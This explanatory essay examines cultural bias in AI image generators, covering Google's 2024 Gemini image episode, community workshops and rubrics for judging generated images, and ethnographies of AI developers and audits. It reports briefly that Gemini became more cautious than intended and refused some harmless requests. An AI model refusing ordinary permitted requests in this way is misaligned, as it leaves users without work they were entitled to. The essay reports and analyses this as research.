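In early February 2024, Google let its chatbot Gemini generate images of people. Users soon got it to draw racially diverse Nazi soldiers, Vikings and American Founding Fathers, according to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*. Google switched the feature off on 22 February.

A day later, a senior vice president at Google gave two causes (Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

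Raghavan didn't explain how the tuning worked. An Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database suggests a hidden step that added words such as "South Asian" to a user's request before the image model received it, a technique OpenAI had introduced in July 2022. Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) quotes Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, who thought Google might have changed the prompt "portrait of a chef" to "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". She also suggested that Google might have prioritized images of people with darker skin. The hidden step is likely but unconfirmed, because Google declined to answer questions.

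Google had a reasonable aim in varying the people in Gemini's images. Gemini's product lead told users that the company wanted the images to reflect its users around the world (Fortune, 2024). Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* adds that a chatbot often doesn't know who is asking, so varied faces make it more likely that the user will like one of the pictures. Varying the faces works for a request to show someone walking a dog, but it fails for German soldiers in 1943 because it takes no account of who served in that army. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) left open whether rewriting prompts could ever be enough, or whether developers would have to diversify the training data.

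Most people could spot Gemini's mistake, but a woman from Kashmir described a similar one that few outsiders would notice. When she asked for "a Kashmiri woman", she got images of women in hijabs. Image sets made for Western users often include a woman in a hijab for diversity, but most people in Kashmir are Muslim, so to her the images showed only the majority. She also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who weren't Muslim.

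### Judging without a scoring scale

She was one of 37 participants in workshops run by Qadri and colleagues at Google Research. Local research partners recruited 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India, and advised on which social differences mattered in each country.

The participants wrote their own prompts, combining an identity with a landmark or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images, and each participant commented individually on whether their own images were good representations. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. The participants then met for four hours, in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India, to compare their judgements and try to improve the prompts.

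Someone who asks for a festival in her own town knows what the picture ought to contain. The drawback is that participants judged different pictures, so the study can't say how often the image model fails or whether another would do better. It does show what people look for. Qadri and colleagues sorted the comments into five dimensions:

- **Incorrectness:** a thing in the picture differs from the real one. Sri Lankan participants could not get a correct image of the Lotus Tower, the country's tallest structure.
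- **Missingness:** something expected is absent. One Sri Lankan saw no beaches in any of the pictures, although "we are an island".
- **Specificity:** the details don't belong to the particular group. An Indian participant thought some saris looked northern and pointed out that a Marathi sari is a little different.
- **Coherence:** the parts don't belong together. One picture showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, which a participant said is never done.
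- **Connotation:** the picture suggests something objectionable. Pakistani participants saw a Western stereotype in a set of pictures where every man had a beard.

A program could check an image of the Lotus Tower against photographs. But it could also find that a boat and a gurdwara were both drawn perfectly and still miss the mistake, much as the camera in Ryle's example could not distinguish a wink from a twitch.

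### What discussion added

In Sri Lanka, one participant rejected a picture of the Sinhalese new year because the clothes were Tamil, the lanterns looked Chinese and nothing in it represented the festival. Another participant, who gave the same picture two out of five, said the mother looked European and a boy seemed to be wearing a sari. A developer could not have identified these problems from the score alone.

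Participants in the Pakistan workshop disagreed about pictures of Pakistani women in traditional clothes. Some thought such pictures made the country look backward. One participant liked to wear crop tops but wouldn't expect to see one in a bazaar, and said the pictures should represent the culture, "as opposed to a small minority of women". Another replied that all the pictures showed the same culture, and that one in four could have shown a more modern woman. Both could have accepted any single picture but disagreed about the set, so a test that scores pictures one at a time would miss their disagreement.

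The same group argued about whether AI should tidy up their streets in images. One participant said that ambassadors would want flattering pictures, but "we want to have stray cats" and electricity poles.

Discussion also filled gaps in participants' knowledge. A participant from Skardu, in northern Pakistan, described ten days of celebrations for the spring festival of Nauroz, including contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses. Another participant had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi, and might well have rejected an accurate image of the contest if judging alone.

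Qadri and colleagues collected everyone's comments beforehand but don't report how many judgements changed. Comparing judgements from before and after would also have helped to show whether people had learned something or just deferred to a confident speaker.

### Turning judgements into a rubric

Asked why a picture was wrong, participants sometimes said only that "there's a vibe". That is a problem for anyone who wants to automate the judgement. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried with physical objects, which are easier to describe than social life. Their 27 participants were blind and low-vision people in the UK and residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The researchers, mostly from Microsoft, chose two objects for each group:

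- a guide cane and a braille notetaker (an electronic device for reading and writing braille);
- Kerala's Kasavu saree and its racing boat, the Chundan Vallam;
- a board game from Tamil Nadu called Pallanguzhi, and the Mridangam, a drum.

The researchers divide measurement into three steps, following a framework from political science. One example of how the steps work is the guide cane, which its user holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles.

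Systematisation turns a vague idea, here a "culturally appropriate" picture of a cane, into an exact definition. Participants heard descriptions of generated images and real photographs, usually with a sighted friend or relative beside them, and said which ones could be shown to the public and why. They imagined holding the cane. They also disliked pictures that resembled a walking stick, which mostly sighted people use. From these comments the researchers wrote a rubric of seven yes-or-no criteria, all of which a picture must meet to pass. The cane must be shaped like a five-foot stick, have white sections and have a tip. It must not be deformed, be a wooden walking stick, have a curved handle or have stripes like a candy cane.

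Operationalisation turns the definition into a measurement. The researchers wrote a prompt that gives GPT-4o a picture and the rubric and asks it to score each criterion 1 or 0. In the application step, they used the prompt to score 50 new pictures of canes from five image models. Because the steps are separate, a blind person can argue about cane handles without knowing anything about automated graders.

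Under the all-or-nothing rule, a picture with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria has only a 35% chance of passing. In the Kerala workshop, most participants accepted four of the 16 pictures of the racing boat, but the ten-point rubric passed only one. Across all six objects, the rubrics matched the participants' majority on more than 80% of the workshop pictures. This is weak support for the rubrics, since the researchers had written them from comments on those same pictures.

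### Rubrics written by a model

For comparison, Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own rubrics. Its rubric for the cane required a red band near the bottom. The researchers had learned in the workshops that red tape often signals that the user is deaf as well as blind, so this rubric would fail an ordinary white cane. The braille notetaker rubric required a screen, which is no use to a blind person. The Mridangam rubric left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. GPT-4o did much better on the Kasavu saree, where its main error was to allow silk as well as cotton.

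The researchers generated only one rubric per object with GPT-4o, and newer models may be more accurate about canes and drums. Even if a model made no factual errors, someone would still have to ask people what they want. For example, many braille notetakers have an ordinary QWERTY keyboard, but the blind participants preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, which emphasises touch and suits their campaign for public spending on accessible technology. Johnson and colleagues present this as a benefit of consulting people, but their final rubric accepts either keyboard.

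### How well the automated grader did

For each object, the team member who had led its workshops labelled the 50 new pictures, and Johnson and colleagues compared those labels with GPT-4o's. The last column shows how often a grader that failed every picture would have matched the human labels.

| Object | Human passed | GPT-4o passed | GPT-4o agreed with human | "Always fail" would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
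| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on 78% to 88% of pictures, but so few pictures passed that failing every one would have done at least as well on every object except the cane. GPT-4o was too lenient on five of the six objects. These figures imply that the human judge had failed about three quarters of the notetaker pictures it passed. On Pallanguzhi it was too strict and recognised only 22% of the good pictures.

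GPT-4o often noticed that a feature was present without checking its form. It found valid braille in 66% of the notetaker pictures, whereas the human found it in 10%. Braille dots form cells of two columns and three or four rows, but many pictures just showed scattered dots. GPT-4o also saw the leather straps used for tuning on 88% of the drums, whereas the human saw them on 32%. Some criteria are hard for anyone to judge from a picture, such as whether a drumhead is goatskin. GPT-4o agreed with the human 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but every cane in the set had them.

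These results complicate Qadri and colleagues' suggestion that automatic methods might be suited to judging whether physical objects are correct, while people should judge social meaning. The arrangement of dots in a braille cell is a clearly physical criterion, and GPT-4o still got it wrong. A better vision model might get it right.

The wording of the rubric caused trouble for people too. A second researcher, who had not been at the workshops, agreed with the first on only 64% of the canes. One reason was that "sections that are a white color" could mean one section or several. For the saree, the two disagreed about what counted as "heavy" embellishment. The rubric didn't say that participants accepted patterns woven into the gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree, but the researcher who had led that workshop remembered this.

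Even so, developers can use a list of failed criteria to see what to fix. Most of the drums that OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 got wrong had unwanted patterns on the body, while those from several other models lacked the black membrane.

### Learning from ratings instead of rules

If people can't put what they know into rules, a model might learn it from their ratings. A team from Microsoft, Canva and two American universities tested this idea in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). The team worked with two Kenyan organisations, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature, and with an American organisation of little people.

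Each organisation had already collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to be seen. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, for instance, wanted to show blind students in education and careers, because many people assume educating them is pointless. The researchers used descriptions from the collections to generate new pictures and asked one designated leader per organisation to rate 300 of them from 1 to 5. They then trained a small multimodal model, which they call a community scorer, on each leader's ratings.

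They tested the scorers on new pictures with Kendall's tau, which compares how often two raters put a pair of pictures in the same order and in opposite orders. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if there is no relation. The scorers reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50 for the three organisations, while the same model without the training stayed near zero. Ignoring ties, 0.50 means that scorer and leader put 75% of pairs in the same order, and 0.22 means 61%. The scorers did better than the strongest existing metric overall, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the three organisations after correction for multiple comparisons.

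The lowest score was for the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments. When its leader rated some pictures a second time, the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of only 0.54, so no scorer could have matched them closely. A scorer also gives no reasons, so a developer whose picture of a blind teacher gets a 2 can't tell whether the problem is the braille or the way she is sitting.

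### Who speaks for a community

The researchers deliberately relied on one leader. Each leader had spent a long time building agreement among members about the photographs, and the researchers argue that this gave the leader authority to rate for the members. Johnson and colleagues instead looked for agreement among participants and left out criteria that they strongly disputed, including whether a cane may have red tape. Under both methods, people who disagree with the leader or the majority have no effect on the score.

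For *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) planned to build a benchmark, but dropped the plan after experts in their first workshops warned against a universal test of culture. Instead, small groups from eight countries, typically of three people, judged 312 images generated by Gemini and found stereotypes in nearly three quarters of them.

One picture of "a person in Switzerland" showed Bavarian lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence. The only German-speaking evaluator, who recognised the clothes as German, gave it 1. A majority vote would have accepted the picture, and a rubric limited to undisputed criteria might have left out the lederhosen.

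The only woman in the Nigerian group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found one picture demeaning, but the two men did not. Only the youngest member of the South Korean group objected to faces with "double eyelids", a feature tied to the country's beauty standards. Agreement in both groups was close to chance, but it was much higher in the Pakistani and Irish groups, whose members were all women of similar age. High agreement may therefore mean only that the researchers recruited similar people.

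Groups also differed on whether stereotypes were demeaning. The Swiss evaluators called every picture of their country stereotypical but none demeaning, because Switzerland promotes the same idealised image to tourists. The Ugandan evaluators called 60% of theirs demeaning. Gemini had shown poor, rural scenes even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, and one evaluator feared that such pictures would keep tourists away.

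Each country had only three people, so these differences could reflect individual taste, as Kiden and colleagues acknowledge. Johnson and colleagues don't claim that their rubrics represent everyone in Kerala. Samples this small can reveal a fault such as the lederhosen, which a developer can confirm with a reference book on Swiss dress, but they can't show what most Pakistanis would like to see in a picture of a bazaar.

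### Cost

Johnson and colleagues needed several workshops to produce 48 criteria for six objects, and they accept that nobody could repeat this for thousands of communities. They suggest having a model draft each rubric and a few community members check it. Light editing is enough if the draft is nearly right, as it was for the saree, but the developer should organise a workshop if the draft contains a serious error, such as requiring a screen on a device for blind people.

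Community scorers take less of the researchers' time, but each still needs 300 ratings. Only one organisation supplied fewer, and its scorer was unreliable. Participants should also be paid for their time. Johnson and colleagues paid £75 for a UK workshop of 45 to 90 minutes and 500 rupees, under £5, for a two-hour workshop in India. The gap is awkward in research meant to give neglected communities more say, even though wages differ between the countries.

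### Has any image model improved?

None of these four studies changed an image generator. Qadri and colleagues leave that to future work, and Johnson and colleagues warn that participants may see no improvement in the models people use.

The trained community scorers did best in a simulation where scorers filtered pictures before a user would see them. They let through 20% to 50% of the pictures that the leaders rated badly and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones, while untrained scorers let through 95% to 100% of the bad ones. A company could add such a filter without retraining its generator, but the filter might still miss pictures of people with deformed bodies, because the researchers had removed such pictures before asking the leaders for ratings.

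A filter can only choose among pictures the generator can make. None of the 50 racing boats in Johnson and colleagues' test met the whole rubric, so a perfect filter would have returned nothing. A Rohingya participant in one of Kiden and colleagues' workshops had tried almost every AI platform and never got a picture in which the people looked Rohingya. If the models had learned too little about what Rohingya people look like, more varied prompts of the kind Google apparently used would not have helped him either.

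Such cases probably call for new training pictures, and collections like the three organisations' photographs could supply some. But other participants in the same workshops worried that companies would take what communities shared and leave them no control over it. One proposed that models should be able to refuse to draw communities that don't want their material used for training.

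## Fieldwork among AI researchers

The people who judged AI pictures of Kerala or Kampala saw only finished images. By then, developers had decided which photographs to collect, what to reward and when the results were good enough. Asking the developers about those decisions has limited use, because people seldom mention assumptions that everyone around them shares.

In laboratory studies, ethnographers look for choices that researchers make without defending them. The method took shape in the 1970s, when Bruno Latour spent about two years in a biology laboratory in California. He and the sociologist Steve Woolgar described this fieldwork in *Laboratory Life* (1979). Being new helps an ethnographer, because colleagues have to explain things to a newcomer that they never say to one another. In *The Objective Function* (2021), the anthropologist Emanuel Moss admits that he sometimes acted more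 naive than he was to get those explanations from machine learning researchers.

### Expert systems and what their builders left out

Diana Forsythe was one of the first anthropologists to study AI researchers. She had done fieldwork in Scotland, and both her parents were computer scientists. In 1987 she joined Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory for a year, and she continued observing and interviewing AI researchers at academic laboratories into the 1990s.

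The researchers Forsythe studied were building expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Roy explains in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation* that a "knowledge engineer", usually a graduate student, questioned the specialist face to face and turned the answers into rules. He reports that Forsythe found these engineers and social scientists had very different ideas of what knowledge is.

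| | Knowledge engineers | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Where knowledge is | In the expert's head | Also in customs and organisations |
| How to collect it | Interview an expert, often only one | Interview people and watch them work |
| How experts reason | By formal rules | In ways that depend on their society and setting |
| Where it applies | Everywhere | Often only locally |

A physician can easily state the rule that a fever with a stiff neck calls for a meningitis test, but she may not think to mention that she also asks the night nurse whether the patient looks worse than yesterday. An engineer who only interviews her could miss that step. Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, described pitfalls of this kind in engineers' interviewing technique and in how they thought about knowledge.

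In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe also reported that the builders applied the word "work" very selectively to their own activities, and were just as selective when they studied the experts their systems were supposed to imitate. If an engineer counts writing code as work, but not calming an impatient client or asking a colleague for help, she is unlikely to ask a physician about such things, and the system's rules will omit them.

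The sociologist Susan Leigh Star had accused computer scientists of "deleting the social". Forsythe argued that they also deleted the cultural, including their own part in selecting and interpreting what went into a system. She thought this helped explain why expert systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", or fail abruptly on cases just outside their rules. The builders saw these failures as a purely technical problem.

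Roy objects that the software forced the narrow view on the researchers. Someone who has to write knowledge as if-then rules will look for knowledge that fits. Other AI researchers were already writing in 1993 that any formal representation leaves things out. His explanation and Forsythe's predict many of the same omissions, so it is hard to choose between them based on her observations of rule-writing. A project she joined in the early 1990s provides better evidence.

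### The migraine system

The project's program took a migraine patient's history before a clinic visit, then explained the condition and its treatment to the patient in everyday language. The team used ethnography from the start, observing consultations and interviewing patients and physicians. Forsythe could therefore watch the builders from inside the project and compare their decisions with what patients had told the ethnographers.

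The physician Tom Ferguson knew Forsythe and summarised her findings in *Necessary Reading* (2002). Many migraine patients most wanted to know whether they could die during a bad attack, but most had never asked their doctors. The doctors knew that nobody dies of migraine, so they thought the question trivial and somehow discouraged it. A program modelled on explanations given in a clinic would leave out the answer too, because the question hardly ever came up there.

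The team included two physicians from the clinic but no nurses, although the nurses spent more time with patients and had more experience teaching them. Neither physician had migraines, but four other team members did and had told Forsythe privately about their pain and fear. In meetings, these four spoke only as professionals and let the physicians say what patients wanted to know, even though they disagreed with them. The ethnographers' interviews also suggested that many women's migraines might be related to domestic violence, but the builders left that possibility out.

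Forsythe's explanation for this last omission, that the builders adopted medicine's view of which causes count, seems better than one based on the rule format. The format can't explain it, because the system already had a list of common triggers and domestic violence could have been included as easily as any other. Her account also shows how the assumption carried into the product, since a program of this kind can only explain what someone has entered. It doesn't show how many patients needed the missing explanation or whether its absence harmed them.

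### Choosing a target in Brooklyn

By the time Moss began his fieldwork, machine learning had largely replaced hand-written rules, so he had to look for assumptions elsewhere. He spent 21 months among machine learning practitioners between 2017 and 2019. For 12 of those months he worked at a Brooklyn laboratory he calls Over the Horizon, which published research reports, built prototypes and advised large companies. He had applied for a job there, and the laboratory took him on as a technical writing intern. He wrote for the newsletter, took notes in client meetings and eventually drafted chapters of the reports. He also attended conferences and short training courses, and interviewed practitioners in New York and San Francisco.

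In a post for CaMP Anthropology, Moss describes how the laboratory chose what to work on. The researchers took turns writing a report. Everyone proposed topics at a whiteboard and helped narrow the list, and the report's author made the final choice. In this case the author chose multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once. The technique dated from the 1990s, but companies had recently begun to use it, and it worked easily with newer programming packages.

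The team then needed a task that would show it off. At a meeting in spring 2018, a senior researcher, whom Moss calls Markus, told his colleagues that "your objective function is subjective". He added that the more fully they could describe their objective, the easier it would be to automate everything else. Moss says Markus meant this without irony. He was giving practical advice, and everyone in the room already knew that the goal was theirs to choose.

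In multi-task learning, choosing the goal includes deciding how much each task matters. Suppose a model has to judge from a product review whether the writer is pleased and whether the review is genuine. The developer combines the penalties for errors on the two tasks in a weighted average, which training then reduces.

| | Penalty, "pleased" | Penalty, "genuine" | Average, equal weights | Average, 70% weight on "pleased" |
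|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Model Y | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.405 |

Model Y wins with equal weights, and Model X wins with the other weights. The developer has to pick the weights, but someone who sees only the final score may take it for an objective measurement. Moss thinks machine learning gets much of its authority from this double meaning of "objective", as a goal and as a claim to neutrality.

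He makes a similar argument about sentiment analysis, the classification of texts such as tweets as positive or negative. A program that does this treats feeling as contained in the words and measurable on a single scale, regardless of who wrote them or why. But "Great, another update" could be praise or sarcasm. Once a team measures its program against a set of labels, its members work on matching the labels and have little reason to ask whether a tweet's words are enough to judge the writer's feeling.

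Moss also traces datasets to their origins. Teachers of machine learning often start with a table of iris measurements that first appeared in a journal of eugenics. But the table contains only flower measurements, so a student's classifier won't be racist because of where the table was published. A dataset's embarrassing origin is much weaker evidence of cultural bias than the migraine team's decision about domestic violence.

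Moss's largest claim is that machine learning conserves the power of institutions that already have it, because its practitioners ask questions that extend that power rather than challenge it. This describes Over the Horizon well, since its clients were large companies, but it is too sweeping for the whole field. The researchers who rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and ran it on school newspapers also used machine learning, and they used it to question a company's choices. Moss expects that objection and argues that the field absorbs its critics by turning ethics and fairness into technical problems that it solves on its own terms. Some of the corrections to survey bias fit his description, since they turned a complaint about culture into a numerical distance for software to reduce.

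### Making ground truth

Florian Jaton spent 30 months with AI teams as both a scholar and a technician. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, he describes how computer scientists build ground truths, the sets of answers they treat as correct. In supervised learning, the team uses some of these answers to build the algorithm and the rest to test it. In the self-supervised learning behind most generative AI, where a model learns from unlabelled material, the team uses the answers only for testing, but those tests still determine which version counts as better.

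Suppose a team is building software that crops photographs around the most important part, and pays people to draw a box around that part. In a wedding picture, they box the bride. The software draws a box three times as large that includes the bride and both sets of parents. A common score divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, which here gives one third. In many tests, anything below one half counts as a miss, even though a family that sees a wedding as a bond between two households might prefer the software's version. The team could spend months raising the score without reconsidering who matters at a wedding.

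Jaton concludes that algorithms mostly retrieve what people have supplied and defined. That goes too far, because a chess program that learns by playing itself finds moves nobody supplied. But people did define what counts as a win, and that part of his argument is the one that matters for cultural bias. He would like social scientists and computer scientists to write joint descriptions of how each ground truth came about.

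In *Pixels and Weights*, the sociologist Isak Engdahl (2025) draws on fieldwork and interviews in several laboratories. In one part, he follows a group of computer vision researchers as they make a benchmark of everyday activities filmed "in the wild". The researchers had to agree which activities to include, how to record them, how annotators should label them and how to score models on the result. Engdahl found that written standards weren't enough to settle this, and that the project also depended on a good deal of less visible work to keep the collaborators coordinated. The finished benchmark therefore partly reflects what the collaborators could agree to count as daily life.

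The other two parts cover building and reusing models. Engdahl describes much of the daily work as "pipeline welding", joining existing software components until they run as one model. No one fully understands how the result works, so colleagues make sense of it together. Researchers also adapt models that others have trained, and rely on a shared understanding of how far they may alter them for local use.

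This makes ethnography harder. Forsythe could sit in the meeting where the builders left something out, but an ethnographer studying a team that adapts another company's model may record every discussion and still miss the decision that matters, because someone at the other company made it years earlier.

### What a start-up called domain knowledge

In *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development* (2018), Rodney Sappington and Laima Serksnyte examined a Silicon Valley start-up that was training neural networks to find early signs of lung cancer in scans. Sappington, who trained as both an anthropologist and a data scientist, was a senior data scientist there in 2014 and 2015. The paper reports that his colleagues puzzled over how much they needed radiologists, whose work the product was meant to support. They kept clinicians as advisers, whose knowledge they called "domain knowledge", but considered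 social scientists "not useful".

The start-up assumed that machine learning applies everywhere while other expertise applies only in its own field. It had some grounds for this, since Google researchers had shown in 2012 that a network could learn to recognise cats from millions of YouTube images without anyone describing a cat to it. But in lung scans, scar tissue can hide a tumour, and the public scans the team used had imperfect labels.

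A visit from a health insurer tested the assumption. The insurer offered billions of transactions and wanted a model that would rank medical practices by their probability of fraud, so that it could drop unnecessary audits. Sappington asked whether it could use the same model to do more audits. An executive replied that this would be bad for business, and that the company never audited a practice twice in one year anyway. According to Sappington and Serksnyte, the insurer had audited Sappington's own surgical practice twice the year before and found nothing wrong.

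A ranking doesn't determine how many practices get audited. The insurer could use the same model to audit the top 20 of 1,000 practices this year and the top 200 the next. Sappington noticed the danger because he had spent late nights assembling records for auditors, the kind of local experience that the start-up undervalued. The authors say it was central to the company's decision about the project. The evidence for the episode is one participant's account of an argument in which he turned out to be right, and the insurer might remember it differently.

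The start-up often looked for a large dataset first and let the problem emerge from it, much as Moss's laboratory in Brooklyn had a technique and went looking for a use. An ethnographer's colleague in Moscow, quoted in *Algorithms and Automation*, took a similar view. Just as a bakery needs customers, he said, "you need to find things for your algorithm to do". In all three places, the people who would live with the result came into the discussion only after somebody had settled what the tool or the data would be.

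### National, professional or company culture?

That resemblance between Brooklyn, Silicon Valley and Moscow suggests a professional culture more than a national one, though three cases are a small basis for this conclusion. Moss has the best evidence for it, because he met the same ideas at training courses and conferences in several cities as well as at his employer's office. Forsythe's migraine team included two professions, and the engineers deferred to the physicians. Other essays in her *Studying Those Who Study Us* deal with gender, and analyse the laboratory as a sort of family in which men remained dominant. The start-up's dependence on investors and on whoever could supply data looks more like company culture, or perhaps just the result of a shortage of money.

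None of these studies compares countries. The anthropologist Sharon Traweek compared particle physicists she observed in the United States and Japan in a 1988 book. For AI, a researcher could observe two companies in each of two countries doing the same job, such as writing instructions for annotators. National culture would be a reasonable explanation if both companies in one country made a choice that neither made in the other, while the profession would be a more likely one if all four made it.

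*Aligning the Self* (2026), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's November meeting, considers national background. It draws on ethnographic research among Iranian AI scientists who have moved to Silicon Valley, and presents two encounters with them. The paper reverses the usual question of alignment by asking how working on AI changes researchers' values. It finds that the scientists use the vocabulary of AI to work on themselves, caught between what remains of an authoritarian religious upbringing and a liberal culture of self-improvement. It also argues that talk of "alignment" belongs to a long liberal tradition of using statistics to manage populations.

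The paper describes how AI influences the scientists, so it can't show whether they build anything differently. An Iranian engineer might notice a chatbot mishandling taarof, but she may be working on chip efficiency or have no say over the instructions that annotators follow.

Visitors have made bolder comparisons between countries. bayesiansapien's *Lambert* (2026) summarises an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who toured six Chinese laboratories in 36 hours. He was struck that the question of how models ought to behave, which preoccupies Western developers, did not seem to shape research there. He also saw less ego in the way the laboratories were organised, and students working as equals. If he is right about model behaviour, Chinese and Western developers differ in what they think their job includes. But his visits averaged at most six hours each, and hosts decide what a visitor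 sees. The staff may also have had views on model behaviour that they didn't want to discuss with an American blogger.

### Getting into the leading companies

Over the Horizon was a consultancy, the Silicon Valley company was a start-up and Forsythe worked in universities. The companies that train the largest models are harder to enter. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), Denain and Hutcheson note that these companies guard their strategies closely, and so look for evidence in their hiring pages. An advertisement for a camera software engineer, for instance, suggests that the company is planning a device with a camera. This is a clever way around the secrecy, but it doesn't reveal assumptions that everyone shares, because those don't appear in job advertisements.

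Researchers can still do fieldwork inside AI teams. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) reports a 12-week ethnography of a team that was developing a language model system and included the first author. It gives a good reason for observing the work from inside: models behave unpredictably and developers change their evaluation criteria as they go, so the criteria in the final document may differ from those the team debated earlier. Twelve weeks is much shorter than Jaton's 30 months, though it may cover most of a small project.

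The journalist Jasmine Sun, who describes her work as an "anthropology of disruption", has interviewed people at the leading companies and calls some of these interviews ethnographies. In a 2026 conversation with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said that she talks to researchers, both friends and strangers, off the record for about an hour each and asks for their broad views on AI. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. A few influential people in the field also told her that they didn't much mind whether humans or AI systems ended up in charge, though she doesn't think this view is common inside the companies.

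Sun's work partly overlaps with ethnography, since she also goes to the parties and conferences, and Moss, like her, keeps people anonymous by giving his colleagues pseudonyms. The main difference is that an hour's interview records what researchers say they believe, and Sun doesn't describe watching them choose data or grade answers. She argues that personal beliefs matter a great deal when so few people can build these systems. That is plausible, but a researcher who worries about teenagers' jobs at a party may tune a model in exactly the same way as a colleague who doesn't.

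### How far to trust a fieldworker

An ethnographer with long access comes to depend on the people she is describing. AcaWiki's *Studying Those Who Study Us* notes that anthropologists had traditionally been more powerful than the people they studied, but that in Forsythe's field the people studied had more power. Moss wrote promotional material for the laboratory he was analysing, and by his own account it was helping to build a market for machine learning. Sappington sat in the insurer's meeting knowing that his company needed the data. People in these positions could soften their criticism to keep their jobs or friends, or sharpen it afterwards to please academic readers.

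Ethnographers reply that closeness makes the findings possible. Four of Forsythe's colleagues trusted her enough to tell her in private that they disagreed with the physicians. Ethnographers who study a single site don't claim to measure how common an assumption is, and Moss and Engdahl moved between several places.

Nobody can repeat Moss's fieldwork, since the laboratory merged with a larger company before he finished and his colleagues have moved on. Many ethnographers would say that a second researcher would notice different things anyway, which is why they ask for reflexivity. This is a fair answer for interpretations, but not for plain facts, such as whether the migraine team had a nurse, which other people who were there could confirm or deny. Forsythe's collected essays set a useful example by including a response from James Fleck and her reply.

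An ethnographer of AI should state how long the fieldwork lasted, who paid for it, and whether the host could veto anything. She should also report who in the laboratory disagreed with the prevailing view, as Forsythe did. If two fieldworkers can get access, they should write up their first impressions separately before comparing notes. None of this needs a large budget, but a company that has doubts about admitting one fieldworker may well refuse to admit two.

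An ethnographer who claims that an assumption ended up in a model also needs evidence about the model. Forsythe's case was unusually simple because the builders she studied wrote rules. In a neural network, the effects of a developer's choice mix with those of the training text and, in a chatbot, those of the reward model. Moss, Jaton and Engdahl show in detail how people settle on targets and labels, but in the accounts discussed here they don't change one of those choices and measure how the model's behavior changes.

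The wedding photographs suggest how someone could test whether a choice observed during fieldwork affects the software. An ethnographer who had watched the team agree to box the bride would predict that the finished software crops out the parents. She could ask a second group of annotators, chosen because they see weddings differently, to label the same pictures, and have the team train a second copy of the software on the new labels. If both copies cropped new photographs similarly, the choice that seemed important in the meeting would have made little difference.

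## Recording developers' decisions while a model is built

Moss published his account of the Brooklyn laboratory about two years after his fieldwork ended. Anyone who wants to change an assumption in a product needs to learn of it sooner. In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Yung-Hsuan Wu proposes that an ethnographer join an AI team and keep a dated record of its decisions while it builds a system. Wu, who did the research for a master's thesis in Geneva, calls this record an ethnographic audit trail and wants auditors to use it.

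### Auditing against principles

Ethics-based auditing means checking an organisation's conduct against moral principles, including ones that go beyond the law. Some auditors turn a principle into a number, for example by measuring whether a model makes more errors for one group than for another. Others turn it into statements and check them against evidence from interviews and documents.

Wu's example of the second approach is the drug company AstraZeneca. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) reports on 12 months of observation there. Under the heading "fair", the company promised to try to use "robust, inclusive datasets". In late 2021 outside auditors spent 14 weeks questioning staff and reading documents, but they didn't examine code, data or model outputs. One employee couldn't see what complete paperwork had to do with AI.

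Wu objects that auditors who start from fixed principles can overlook a problem that the principles don't cover. An auditor checking for inclusive data might count the Iranians in a dataset and never ask what its annotators had been told about politeness. Wu also objects that auditors arrive after the model is finished, when staff describe their decisions without mentioning the options they rejected or the reasons for their final choice.

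This is a little unfair to the AstraZeneca audit. The auditors asked open questions about how and why staff had built particular systems, and one of them said the richest information came from following up the answers. Wu also credits the auditors with turning the principles into statements, but AstraZeneca had done that itself. In theory, such audits needn't come late. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021) recommends that they be continuous, document decisions and feed into redesign, though it says few audits will manage all this at once.

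### How a team in Belgrade defined a good summary

From October to December 2023, Wu studied the AI team of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that supports diplomats from small and developing states. He visited the team's office in Belgrade twice, joined meetings online and interviewed staff. He was also a paid intern at the foundation and wrote some code for the system he was studying. The system reported on international conferences by transcribing recordings and passing the transcripts to models that wrote summaries. Some versions also let users ask a chatbot about what speakers had said.

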